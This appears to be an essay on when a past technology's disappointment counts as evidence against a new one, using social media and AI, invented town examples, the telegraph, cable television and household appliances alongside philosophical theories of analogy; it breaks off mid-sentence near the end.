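# When a past technology's failure is evidence against a proposed change

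## The argument and its five steps

People often argue against a new technology, or for slowing or reshaping it, by pointing to an earlier one that disappointed. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2025) made this kind of argument about artificial intelligence (AI) in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*. They wrote that social media "was supposed to amplify our voices" but ended up controlling its users, and that the companies behind the popular AI products have "every incentive to follow the same path."

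An argument like this rests on an analogy, a comparison that picks out the ways in which two things resemble each other. An analogy becomes an argument when somebody uses the resemblances that everyone accepts to support a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: S is similar to T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T also has Q, or something like it. Philosophers call S the source and T the target.

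Plainer names help when the subject is technology or social change. The precedent is the earlier technology or transformation from which the argument starts, such as social media. It is not binding, as a legal precedent can be. The proposal is the change now under debate, even if hundreds of millions of people already use it, as they do AI. The ideal is the good that promoters said a technology or change would bring, and the shortfall is the gap between that ideal and what happened.

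Saying that a technology fell short of its promise is a weaker claim than saying it did harm. A drug that was expected to cure a disease but only eases the pain has fallen short, yet patients are still better off with it. Sanders and Schneier make both claims about social media. They say it fell short by not giving individuals the power and influence they expected, and that it does harm by damaging mental health and endangering democracy.

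Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The claim about the past: people adopted the precedent in hope of an ideal, and it fell short.
2. The explanation: it fell short because of some cause.
3. The transfer: that cause will be at work in the proposal.
4. The forecast: so the proposal will probably fall short.
5. The decision: so people should reject, delay or redesign the proposal.

In public debate, speakers usually state only steps 1 and 5. Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* reports that at a US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to meet it on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media* reports a similar argument by Senator Maria Cantwell at a hearing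 on children's screen time. She said that Congress had spent a decade failing to act on social media, so it should set standards for AI and meanwhile let the states protect their children. In these remarks, neither senator explains why social media went wrong or why AI would go wrong in the same way.

At another hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal came closer to naming a cause. According to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, the mistake with social media was "to delay and disregard the danger." This blames Congress and assumes that it would have written rules that worked if it had acted sooner, a claim that needs defending.

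### The missing middle

Lander University's *Enthymemes*, part of an online introduction to logic, defines an enthymeme as an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Aristotle gave an example with the same form as the senators' remarks. The Thebans' war on the Phocians had been an evil to the Thebans, so a war on the Thebans would be an evil to the Athenians. Aristotle pointed out that this follows only if we also assume that making war on neighbors is an evil in general. Once this assumption is stated, a listener can ask whether it is true and look for a war between neighbors that turned out well.

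A speaker loses little by leaving out the middle steps of the argument, because the audience fills them in. Walton and Hyra (2018), in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, analyzed a *Newsweek* article that compared President Obama, on six points, with Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. On their reading, the article's conclusion was that Obama should resign. Its force depended on readers who knew how the 1930s ended and could supply the missing premises.

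Social media suits this treatment even better, because nearly everyone has their own version of step 2. One listener blames advertising and another blames legislators for failing to act. Both can approve when a senator vows not to repeat the mistakes of social media, but they may still agree on nothing that would help decide what to do about AI.

Sanders and Schneier's essay of 2025 also moves quickly from the promise that failed to the choices ahead, but the two had written out most of the middle a year earlier, in Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media*. With the gaps filled from there, the argument goes like this:

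1. Social media companies promised individuals connection, power and influence, and their platforms came to dominate users' time and attention.
2. This happened because of five attributes of social media (advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization) in a market that US lawmakers left almost unregulated.
3. AI has the same five attributes, and its makers face the same incentives.
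4. So AI will probably end up controlling its users too, unless somebody intervenes.
5. So governments and users should change the terms on which companies offer AI, through clearer legal liability, privacy law, state taxes on AI companies and a preference for public or nonprofit alternatives.

Only step 4 had to be partly reconstructed. In 2025 the two asked whether AI would be the same and urged wariness, but they gave no probability. Whether the five attributes caused the damage and whether AI shares them are large questions, each with its own literature.

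Sanders and Schneier do not oppose AI, and step 5 calls for redesign rather than rejection. "It doesn't have to be that way," they write, and in their earlier essay they name one big difference between the cases: with AI it is not too late. This view depends on the cause they give in step 2. In their account, the five attributes can do good or ill depending on who controls them, so limits on their use would change the outcome. A critic who thought the trouble came from connecting billions of people at all, under any rules, would have to argue for rejection, because redesign would not help. The explanation in step 2 therefore supports the forecast and also narrows down which decision could help.

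A newer version of the argument includes more of the middle steps. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) attributes social media's problems to audits that companies could cancel at will, weak privacy law and bad incentives, and sees the same conditions around chatbots. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, also points out that outsiders can study what a social media feed shows the public, while only the user and the company can see a chat. Differences usually weaken an analogy, but this one strengthens Belli's concern about audits.

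One objection to filling in missing steps is that premises seem to be missing only because analysts insist on sorting what people say into premises and conclusions. Dan Levi argued this in 1995, according to *The Problem of Missing Premises*, and he had a point, at least about short remarks. A senator opening a hearing may simply want colleagues to pay attention, and a critic who supplies a weak step 2 and then refutes it has not refuted the senator. The risk is small with Sanders and Schneier, since they published the steps. With a single sentence from a hearing, the fair course is to ask the speaker which cause they mean, or else to fill in the strongest one available.

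### How the argument fails

Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, notes that critics can attack an argument's premises, its conclusion, or the inference that joins them. The five steps make it easier to say exactly where an objection applies. An invented case shows this better than AI does, because readers are unlikely to have feelings about it. A town built a tram line to reduce traffic, but few people rode it. The council is now debating a bus line. An opponent argues that the tram failed, that it failed because it ran only once an hour, that the bus would also run once an hour, that the bus would therefore fail, and that the town therefore shouldn't build the line.

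Suppose the timetable has a bus every six minutes. The transfer (step 3) is then false, though the tram still failed and its hourly service may still be the reason. Suppose instead that the bus will run hourly, but the tram failed because its route missed the hospital and the station. Step 3 is then true but doesn't support the forecast, because the explanation (step 2) identified the wrong cause. Or suppose the opponent correctly forecasts that few people will ride the bus. The council could accept steps 1 to 4 and still build the line, because those few riders may have no other way to get to work and the line may be cheap.

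If one step fails, the earlier steps are unaffected, and the later ones lose only the support that depended on it. The one real dependence is between the first two steps. If the trams were in fact full, there was no shortfall to explain, though hourly service might still be a bad idea for a bus.

Some made-up numbers make the point about the forecast sharper. Say a council member is 90% sure that the tram fell short, 70% sure that infrequent service was the cause if it did, and 60% sure that the bus will share the fault if both of those are true. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%. Three claims that each look fairly safe come out, together, as less likely than not. That 38% is still not the forecast, because the bus could disappoint for some other reason. If it would disappoint 90% of the time when the whole chain holds and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the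 forecast is

0.38 × 0.9 + 0.62 × 0.4 ≈ 0.59.

Then the member sees the six-minute timetable. The argument no longer holds, and the estimated chance of failure falls to 40%. People who have refuted a comparison with a past failure tend to forget that the proposal could still fail, and talk as though they had shown that it will succeed.

The step from forecast to decision changes the kind of claim, and the change is easy to miss. Walton and Hyra distinguish two forms of argument from analogy. The factual form concludes that something true in the first case is also true in a similar second case. The action form concludes that the right thing to do in the first case is also right in the second. They worry that a listener will confuse the two and act on a conclusion that the speaker offered only as fact. Blumenthal's remark takes the action form (Congress should have moved early on social media,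 so it should move early on AI). It leaves the forecast unstated, although the advice makes little sense unless AI is likely to cause trouble that early laws can prevent.

### Three strengths of conclusion

People can accept the same comparison and still disagree about how much it proves. It might show that a shortfall is worth checking for, that one is likely, or that one will happen. Many arguments about analogies start because one side makes the weakest of these claims and the other rebuts the strongest.

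"Worth checking" is a respectable conclusion with a long history. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that since the other planets orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons, it was "not unreasonable to think" that they too had living inhabitants. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, from its color to its smell. He asked whether lightning too would be drawn to pointed metal and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Lightning does strike pointed rods, while nobody has found inhabitants on the other planets, but both arguments justified investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this sense of "plausible," in which an idea has passed a first screening and deserves investigation, from the sense in which an idea has some degree of probability. It also warns that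 translating one into the other is hard.

A comparison can be worth considering even when the two cases differ greatly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz found that several uses of the comparison, including warnings about what has failed before, don't require a close likeness, though critics often dismiss such work because the technologies are so different. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it, on one account because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance. Even if AI doesn't resemble uranium, this is a reason to ask whether rivals would see a proposed AI treaty as a way to freeze one country's lead, though they might not.

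Concluding that a proposal will "likely" fail takes more support. It requires an established cause for the precedent's failure, evidence that the same cause will operate in the proposal, and some idea of how such proposals turn out when it doesn't. In the tram example, the forecast needed three uncertain premises and two conditional estimates. Steps 1 and 5 alone can't justify this conclusion, however bad the precedent was.

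An analogy can settle a question in engineering. The equations for an ideal fluid have the same mathematical form as those for a twisted structure, so engineers can measure water in a system of pipes and, within the limits of the idealization, work out the stresses in a structure that nobody has built yet. No two social changes share their equations, so an analogy between them can't settle whether an alarm is justified, whether people use it to raise the alarm or to calm it. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, sees the current chatbot bills as a reflex that every new technology triggers. Even if that is right, this particular alarm may or may not be justified. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* criticizes people who cite past panics as a reason to stay calm now: "Argument by analogy displaces argument on the merits."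 That criticism is fair against anyone, on either side, who stops at the analogy.

How strong the conclusion has to be depends on what the speaker wants done. Walton and Hyra make a related point about courts, where a criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a civil case requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, and an analogy is a small part of either. A senator who wants a hearing on AI has to show only that the possible harm is worth checking. Arguing for Belli's outside audits takes little more, since an audit is meant to find out whether a chatbot does harm. The state taxes that Sanders and Schneier suggest would charge AI companies for costs they impose on the public, so anyone arguing for them from the record of social media has to show that such costs are at least likely.

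## What makes one case evidence about another

Step 3 of the argument, the transfer, applies a conclusion about the precedent to the proposal. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to say when that is legitimate. Their answers are easier to compare on a smaller example than social media and AI, such as the argument that online citizens' assemblies will not revive local democracy because cable television did not.

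A citizens' assembly is a group of residents whom a town picks by lot to study a public question and recommend an answer. In this example, the assembly meets by video. The details of the cable case are invented. Promoters promised the town that a community channel would bring people back into local politics. The channel showed council meetings, and a free studio with paid staff helped residents make their own programs. Few residents made any, and most viewers didn't watch for long. The council could ignore whatever residents said on air, and interest in local politics stayed as low as before.

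### Counting resemblances

The simplest test is to count the properties two cases share. In *A System of Logic* (1843), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance between two things makes it more probable that they share a further feature, unless we know the resemblance is irrelevant. On his account, if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability is 0.9 that any other property of one also belongs to the other. Mill added that we must already know a good deal about both things, so he dismissed Reid's argument that other planets are inhabited.

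Cable and the assemblies both reach residents at home on a screen and come with a promise to revive local democracy, and the council may ignore the results of both. They differ in who takes part and how. Anyone could tune in to the cable channel and watch, while assembly members are picked by lot and question officials and vote. The channel also had a studio and staff to help people take part, which the assemblies will lack. Because the two cases agree on three of these six points, the assemblies have an even chance of failing as cable did.

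An opponent could now split the first agreement into four (both reach people at home, use a screen, save a trip to the town hall, and run in the evening) and get six out of nine, or 67%. A supporter could split the lottery into four differences (letters of invitation, a fixed number of seats, a fixed term, and a mix of ages) and get three out of nine, or 33%. Both would have changed the count without learning anything about cable or assemblies. In 1956 Roy Harrod tried to give Mill's idea a firmer basis by treating the known properties as a random sample of all the properties, but nobody picks the properties at random. People who favor a comparison look for similarities, and its critics look for differences.

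Even an honest count of resemblances would go wrong, because some resemblances provide no evidence. Achinstein pointed out in 1964 that "has the same color as," among swans, works logically just like "has the same length as" among line segments. Every swan matches itself in color, the matching runs both ways, and two swans that match a third also match each other, all of which is true of lengths too. Swans of one color commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect line segments of one length to do so. Mill did exclude resemblances known to be irrelevant, but his method then depends on knowing which ones those are, and counting can't show that.

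In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, the computer scientists Davies and Russell (1987) gave an example that is even harder for Mill. Somebody examines a single red robin and finds that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak is scratched. It is reasonable to expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but silly to expect its beak to be scratched. The two birds are equally similar in both inferences, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only one inference is good.

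### The table of similarities and differences

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes distinguished three kinds of analogy between two cases. The positive analogy consists of the features they are known to share, the negative analogy of their known differences, and the neutral analogy of the features known in one case but not yet in the other. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set such features out in a table with a column for each case. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces her simplest example, which compares the Earth with the moon. Both are spherical, only the Earth has an atmosphere, and the Earth has humans, while the moon's entry for humans is a question mark.

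Here is the same kind of table for the invented town:

| Feature | Cable television (precedent) | Online assemblies (proposal) | Keynes's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches residents at home on a screen | yes | yes | positive |
| Promoters promise a revival of local democracy | yes | yes | positive |
| Council may ignore what residents say | yes | yes | positive |
| What residents do | mostly watch | question officials and vote | negative |
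| Who takes part | anyone who tunes in | people the town picks by lot | negative |
| Studio and staff help people take part | yes | no | negative |
| Local newspaper covers it | no | not known | neutral |
| Local democracy revives | no | ? | neutral (the point at issue) |

Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in such a table. Horizontal relations, which run across a row, are the similarities and differences between the cases. Vertical relations, which run down a column, connect the features of a single case, usually as cause and effect. Mill's count uses only the horizontal relations.

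The vertical relations decide whether the argument works, because the table's entries and the count are the same under either explanation of why cable failed. If cable failed because watching gave residents nothing to do, the relevant row is the one on what residents do, where the assemblies differ. This is a critical difference, one that removes or reverses what produced the outcome in the precedent, so the argument against the assemblies does not work. If cable instead failed because the council ignored what people said and they gave up, the council's freedom to ignore them is a relevant similarity, a shared feature that helped to produce the outcome, and the argument looks quite good.

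### Causes, and which way they push

Hesse therefore set conditions on the vertical relations as well as the horizontal ones. The two cases must share observable features. The vertical relations must be causal in some scientifically acceptable sense. And the new case must not have been shown to lack an essential feature of the known case that is closely tied to the cause. Her example was the old comparison of heat with a fluid, which she thought became unacceptable once physicists found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. By her causal condition, a shared screen is no reason to expect the same result from cable and assemblies unless somebody can say how the screen affected local politics.

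Each of the three conditions is too strict in some cases. Physicists and mathematicians have reasoned well from cases that share a mathematical form but nothing observable. Franklin knew of twelve properties that lightning shared with the electrical fluid, and he guessed that lightning would also be attracted to pointed metal. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, but they went together so regularly that his guess was a good one. Similarly, if most local forums of every sort had faded within a few years, the town council would have some reason to expect the assemblies to fade, even without knowing why. A single failed channel is not enough to establish such a regularity.

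What counts as "essential" depends on the conclusion. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests by analogy that, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume, which is true. Flat and solid shapes differ greatly, but that difference doesn't undermine this conjecture. So nobody can mark a row of the table as essential before knowing what the argument is for.

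Some bad arguments also meet Hesse's causal condition. The philosopher of science John Norton gives the example of light in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Sound waves and water waves need something to travel through, and the link is clearly causal. Physicists who knew that light was a wave inferred that it too had a medium, the ether, but the idea lost support after Einstein introduced relativity. They understood the cause in the known cases, but it didn't operate in the new one. To find out whether a cause in a precedent would also operate under a proposal, we need evidence about the proposal.

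In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure mapping, an account that rates a comparison by its form. An analogy matches relations rather than separate features, and it is better when the relations belong to one connected system. "Both use a screen" is an isolated match. "The council ignores residents, which makes them feel that speaking is pointless, which makes them stop" is a chain of causes, and if its first links match in the assemblies, the rest of the chain is a prediction about them. This improves on counting similarities, and it matches how people think. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) summarizes experiments in which people preferred to carry over connected systems of relations rather than separate ones.

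People are much worse at finding the right case in the first place. In a 2015 experiment that Gentner describes, Trench and Minervino gave people scenarios analogous to films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to come up with a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it didn't. So a proposal for online assemblies may remind people of cable television, which was also new and came on a screen. A neighborhood committee that met in a church hall might be more instructive, if the council ignored it too, but it is less likely to come to mind.

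A well-matched structure can also mislead. Scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and McKay argued by analogy in 1993 that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today but was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica matches present-day Mars more closely than ancient Mars. Structure mapping therefore gives more support to life on Mars now than to life there then. This is backwards, because the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of the cold, and a warmer climate makes life more likely.

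The studio and its staff had a similar role in the town. They made it easier to take part, and cable failed anyway. The assemblies will have no such help, which strengthens the case against them because the proposal lacks something that pushed against failure. Under Mill's rule, however, this difference weakens the case, and under structure mapping it is one match fewer. A table like the one above should therefore mark, for every row that matters, whether the feature pushed toward the outcome or away from it.

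In Gentner's account, a structural match gives only candidate inferences, which people must then check against what they know about the new case and, if they have a goal, for relevance to it. Psychologists still dispute whether people handle causal analogies by a separate process, as Lee and Holyoak have argued, or by the same matching they use for pictures and sums. Either way, structure fails as a test of arguments because, as the Mars example shows, a closer match can support a worse inference.

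### Knowing what matters without knowing the answer

An argument from a single precedent is either unnecessary or weak. If an opponent of assemblies already knows that every forum a council may ignore will fail, it follows that the assemblies will fail, and the failure of cable adds nothing. In the same way, the Thebans' war on the Phocians would add nothing for someone who already knew that wars between neighbors are evil. If the opponent doesn't already know the rule about forums, one cable channel is weak evidence for it.

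Davies and Russell found a middle position. Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang of the same design, with the same engine. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too. If John's car is red, that is no reason to think that Bob's is. People know in advance that make, model, year, engine and condition settle what a car is worth, even when they have no idea what that amount is. For a yes-or-no question, this kind of knowledge has the form

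either every P is Q, or no P is Q.

In the town's case, either every forum of a certain kind fails or none does, so looking at one settles which. When the outcome is a quantity such as a price, the rule is that for any two cases x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y), where F stands for the factors and G for the outcome. Davies and Russell called this a determination rule. It makes the inference from one case to another deductively valid, but the known case is still needed, because without the $3,500 price of John's car nobody could price Bob's.

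In the town's case, a determination rule might be that a forum's influence over decisions and the effort of taking part together determine whether residents stay involved. Under that rule, a second community channel with the same influence and effort would end as the first one did. The assemblies have the same influence as cable but take more effort, so the rule doesn't predict whether they will fail or succeed.

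Nobody has a rule like this for local democracy. Researchers don't have one even for drugs, which is partly why they test drugs on animals to catch effects that no theory has led them to expect. A later paper, *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), offers a statistical counterpart called uniformity, which suits social questions better but still requires somebody to know the factors. In practice, the idea is useful for deciding what to ask first. Davies and Russell noted that experts often can't state a full theory of an outcome but can list the factors that go into it. A council could ask opponents for that list before anybody mentions cable, so that they can't choose the factors to fit the precedent.

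### A clear link and no known break

The philosopher Paul Bartha requires less. In his account, an argument from analogy is good if it meets two conditions. First, there must be an explicit link, within the known case, between the shared features and the outcome. Second, there must be no critical difference, meaning that no feature the link depends on is known to be absent from the new case. The link can be causal, but it can also be a statistical association or a proof, as with the rectangles, where the features that matter are those the proof uses.

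Some old court cases illustrate the second condition. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in it. The maker could foresee that carelessness would hurt somebody, and the customer could not inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair had caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a worker injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and even knew about the defects. A lift is much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts considered only the feature on which the maker's duty depended.

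The opponent of the assemblies must therefore say why cable failed. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) restates Bartha's two conditions: at least one of the factors behind the outcome must be known to hold in the new case, and none may be known to fail there. The argument does not meet the second condition if cable failed because residents only watched, but it meets both if cable failed because the council ignored them.

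This test is lenient because an unknown entry never blocks the argument. When a proposal is still a one-page sketch with little settled, almost any precedent that shares one factor with it can be used against it. This supports Mill's demand that we know a good deal about both cases. Bartha's defense is that passing the test shows only that the conclusion is worth checking. The leniency does little harm if passing means no more than that, but it would do harm if someone treated an argument that passed as a forecast.

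### Is there a general rule?

These accounts differ a good deal, but nearly all agree that a similarity counts only where it bears on the outcome. Hesse requires it to be part of a cause, Davies and Russell require it to be one of the factors that settle the answer, and Bartha requires the link in the known case to depend on it. Structure mapping fits least well because it rates a match by its form, though even there people must check the results against the facts.

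Norton accepts the point and draws a more radical conclusion from it. If everything depends on facts about the particular cases, he argues, then those facts are enough to justify the inference, and no general rule of analogy is needed or possible. Every simple rule has counterexamples, and every repaired rule is longer, applies to fewer cases and still leaves something to intuition. An inference is justified by a local fact that covers both cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that points of light appeared on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and then merged with it. He compared them to mountain peaks that catch the sun before the plains do, and worked out that the tallest were about four miles high. On Norton's reading, the inference depended on the fact that straight rays of light were falling on an uneven body, and the moon's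 resemblance to the Earth was only a convenience. Galileo could as well have thought of a person turning toward a lantern in a dark room, whose nose lights up first.

If Norton is right, we improve an analogy by measuring something. *The Material Theory of Induction* describes how engineers treat the Reynolds analogy, which compares how a gas flowing through a tube loses speed through friction with how it loses heat to the walls. The analogy amounts to an equation, f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St the transfer of heat. It is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers judged the analogy by testing the equation, not by weighing similarities against differences. The equation holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow, but it fails for smooth flow and for liquids even in turbulent flow.

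The equivalent for the town would be a claim such as "residents drift away from local forums that can't change anything." If that is true, it applies to both cable and the assemblies, and the council could test it on its youth parliament or its planning hearings. Cable would then be only one of several cases in the argument.

Bartha agrees that nobody has a universal rule and doesn't expect one. His objection is that Norton often has the order wrong, because an analogy may be what leads people to discover the fact that covers both cases. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that the separate lines in the light from hydrogen might be like the notes of a tuning fork or a violin string. They had no independent evidence for this, so they tested it by looking for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The idea was wrong, but many people found it plausible at the time, and Bartha thinks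 a theory of analogy should let us judge whether such an idea is worth pursuing before anyone knows whether it is right.

Norton (2020), in *Author’s Responses*, says that he agrees with almost everything in Bartha's paper but keeps his position. The fact behind the violin-string comparison was false, so the inference had no warrant, and in his view "that is just as it should be." He is trying to explain what makes an analogical inference good, not how scientists find good analogies. The fact behind the inference has to be true, but nobody needs to have stated it or even know it.

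By then Norton and Bartha are mostly answering different questions. Norton's is what would make an inference sound, and Bartha's is what a reasonable person can conclude before the facts are in. (Bartha also wrote the Stanford encyclopedia's entry on analogy, so its verdicts on the rival theories come from someone with a theory of his own.) An argument from cable that passes Bartha's test deserves some of the council's time. But before anybody says that the assemblies will *probably* fail, somebody should have found the fact that Norton requires, or at least good evidence of it.

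### One precedent, several conclusions

Whether cable television is a good precedent for online assemblies depends on the outcome in question. It can be a good precedent for one conclusion and useless for another, just as John's Mustang is a good guide to the price of Bob's Mustang but not to its color.

The cable channel's failure is good evidence that few residents will watch recordings of the assembly's sessions, because the channel offered the same people much the same material, long unedited discussion of local business, and they turned it off. It is almost no evidence that assembly members will stop attending. Cable viewers never had a seat, a vote or a letter of invitation, and changing the channel is very different from missing a meeting where the other members will notice. The failure is no evidence at all that assemblies would damage local democracy, because the channel fell short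 of its promise but left local politics no worse than before.

The original claim, that assemblies won't revive local democracy, falls somewhere in between, and exactly where depends on why cable failed. People who argue about whether two technologies are "really alike" often have different conclusions in mind, and each side may be right about its own.

A row of the table that is irrelevant to one conclusion can decide another. The promoters' promise to revive local democracy had no bearing on whether people watched the channel or will attend the assemblies. But if the council wants to know how far to trust the assemblies brochure, and the same consultant wrote the cable brochure, that promise is the most relevant similarity between the two cases.

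## Did the earlier technology fall short, and of what?

The example of the invented town assumes that cable television fell short. With a real technology, somebody has to show that it did, and the answer depends on three choices that people seldom state. The first is whose ideal to use, because inventors, sellers, officials and ordinary buyers usually hope for different things. The second is what to compare the technology's results with, which can be the promise itself, the world before the technology, or the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. The third is when to judge the results.

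### A toast to world peace

At a New York banquet toasting Samuel Morse in December 1868, the toastmaster said Morse's telegraph had "annihilated both space and time." Mosco quotes this among many such tributes in *From Here to Banality* (2002). Another toast of the period credited the telegraph with "promoting peace and harmony throughout the world," and a magazine writer predicted that wars would cease.

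The telegraph failed to bring the promised peace. In July 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a conversation between his king and the French ambassador so that it read like a snub, and gave it to the press. France declared war within a week. When the First World War began in 1914, cables had connected the warring capitals for decades. According to a post at The New Atlantis, people who expected peace from the telegraph assumed that every conflict comes from a shortage of information. France and Prussia had conflicting interests, which faster messages could not remove.

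The telegraph did a great deal of good compared with what came before it. News that had taken more than a week to cross the Atlantic by steamship arrived the same day, and merchants could learn a foreign price before they shipped their goods. Nothing else available in the 1860s could have done the same job. So the telegraph is a fair precedent for doubting claims that a new way of communicating will bring peace, but it gives no reason to think people should have done without the telegraph.

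### Whose hopes

The merchants and railroad companies that used the telegraph wanted quick prices and orderly trains, and they got them. Electric motors also disappointed one group and pleased another. According to ETHW's *How They Won the Market*, a history of the motors' competition with steam, people at first expected electric drive to end centralized industry and revive small businesses and craft shops. Instead it powered mass production like Henry Ford's. A craftsman in the 1920s could reasonably have concluded that electric drive had fallen short, while a manufacturer was making more money than ever.

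Several groups had different hopes for cable television. From the 1940s, small businesses put aerials on hilltops and ran wires to towns with poor reception. By the late 1960s larger companies wanted to enter the cities, and Surman, in *Wired Words*, describes how preachers, civil rights activists, officials and journalists took up their cause. In May 1970 the journalist Ralph Lee Smith called in *The Nation* for an "electronic highway system" with national backing, like the interstate roads. Advocates expected cable to improve education, prevent crime and strengthen democracy. Mosco notes that one think-tank report recommended it as a cure for the urban riots of the 1960s.

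The media scholar Thomas Streeter, whom Surman quotes, summed up what followed as "repeated high hopes followed by repeated disappointments." Cable stayed a one-way medium, and the industry that its supporters had expected to break the broadcasters' oligopoly formed a new one. But some advocates had asked for much less. They wanted channels on which any resident could show a program, they made the cable companies pay for them, and the channels went on the air. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, had wanted a system with forty channels. Viewers eventually got far more, though the added channels did not necessarily bring the cultural diversity he wanted.

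Anyone who argues from cable to a new proposal should check whether cable kept the same promise that the proposal makes. Streeter's verdict matters if the promoters of online assemblies say that the assemblies will revive democracy. If they say only that any resident will be able to speak, the community channels are the better precedent, because they did give residents that chance.

### Fifty-two hours a week

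Household appliances allow a much closer test, because thousands of women kept diaries of how they spent their time. Sellers told women they would have more time. Her Half of History's *The 20th Century Housewife and Beyond* (2022) quotes an electricity advertisement's description of the successful mother: "She does not give to sweeping the time that belongs to her children."

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household machines had not saved housewives time. In her *Invention & Technology* article "Less Work For Mother?", she puts the average American housewife's work at fifty to sixty hours a week in the early twentieth century and the same half a century later.

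*Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (2008), by the economist Valerie Ramey, gives more careful estimates. She counted cooking, cleaning, laundry, shopping, running the household and caring for family members. The early diarists were not typical of the country, and many were farm wives. So she used one set of 1920s diaries to estimate how a housewife's hours varied with her schooling and the number and ages of her children, then applied the result to census figures for each decade. From 1965 she could use national surveys. The 1920s pattern implies 52.5 hours a week for married housewives in 1960, close to the 51.8 found in the 1965 survey.

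| Hours of housework a week, ages 18–64 | 1900 | 1930 | 1965 | 1975 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married women without paid jobs | 58.0 | 54.0 | 51.8 | 43.5 | 44.6 |
| All women | 46.8 | 43.2 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
| All men | 3.9 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| Men and women together | 24.7 | 24.4 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 23.2 |

The early figures for men and for women with jobs come from only a few studies, so they are rougher than those for housewives.

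Many economists had believed in a far bigger improvement, and their mistake shows that claims that a technology succeeded need checking as much as claims that it failed. Stanley Lebergott had estimated that housewives' work fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966, and other economists repeated his estimate. When Ramey checked his sources, she found that for one key figure he had used the weekly hours of everybody in the household, including hired help (102), instead of the housewife's own (56). Another source, the activist Charlotte Gilman, had only assumed her numbers for a hypothetical example.

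Measured against their promise, the appliances had fallen short by 1965. Housewives worked about six hours a week less than in 1900, and Ramey could explain all of that by changes in their families and schooling. The appliances look more successful by 2005, when women as a whole did 17.5 hours a week less housework than in 1900. Most of that drop came after 1965, and *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* also finds a large fall, of 12.4 hours a week between 1965 and 2010. But men's weekly housework rose by almost 13 hours between 1900 and 2005, so the average for men and women together barely changed. Women also took paid jobs. Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men* extends Ramey's series to 2023 and finds that women aged 25 to 54 did almost 22 hours a week less work at home than in 1900 but only about 4 hours less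 work in total, so most of the time they saved at home did not become leisure.

### Where the saved effort went

The machines were a clear improvement on what came before. Cowan wrote that nobody who has tried to wash a sheet by hand without hot running water would want to go back. But the average housewife spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964, because families washed much more. Men stopped wearing detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt went into the wash. Housewives changed two sheets a week instead of one, and by the 1980s the average housewife was washing roughly ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. People also vacuumed their rugs every week, where they had once cleaned them twice a year.

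The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whose work Ramey discusses, gives another reason standards rose. Just as the appliances were spreading, the public was learning about germs and nutrition, and people came to see a clean house as a matter of health.

The machines also replaced servants. In 1918 General Electric advertised its vacuum cleaner as better than a maid because it wouldn't quit, get drunk or ask for a raise. Servants worked about eight hours a week per American household in 1900 and about one hour by 1950, though other causes, including limits on immigration, contributed to the decline. One wife told researchers in the 1920s, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid." The machines did the work of servants, as General Electric had promised, and this is partly why housewives gained no extra time.

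The steady total also hides a large change in what housewives did. Ramey compared two groups from the 1920s with the national survey of 1965, when the average household was about the same size:

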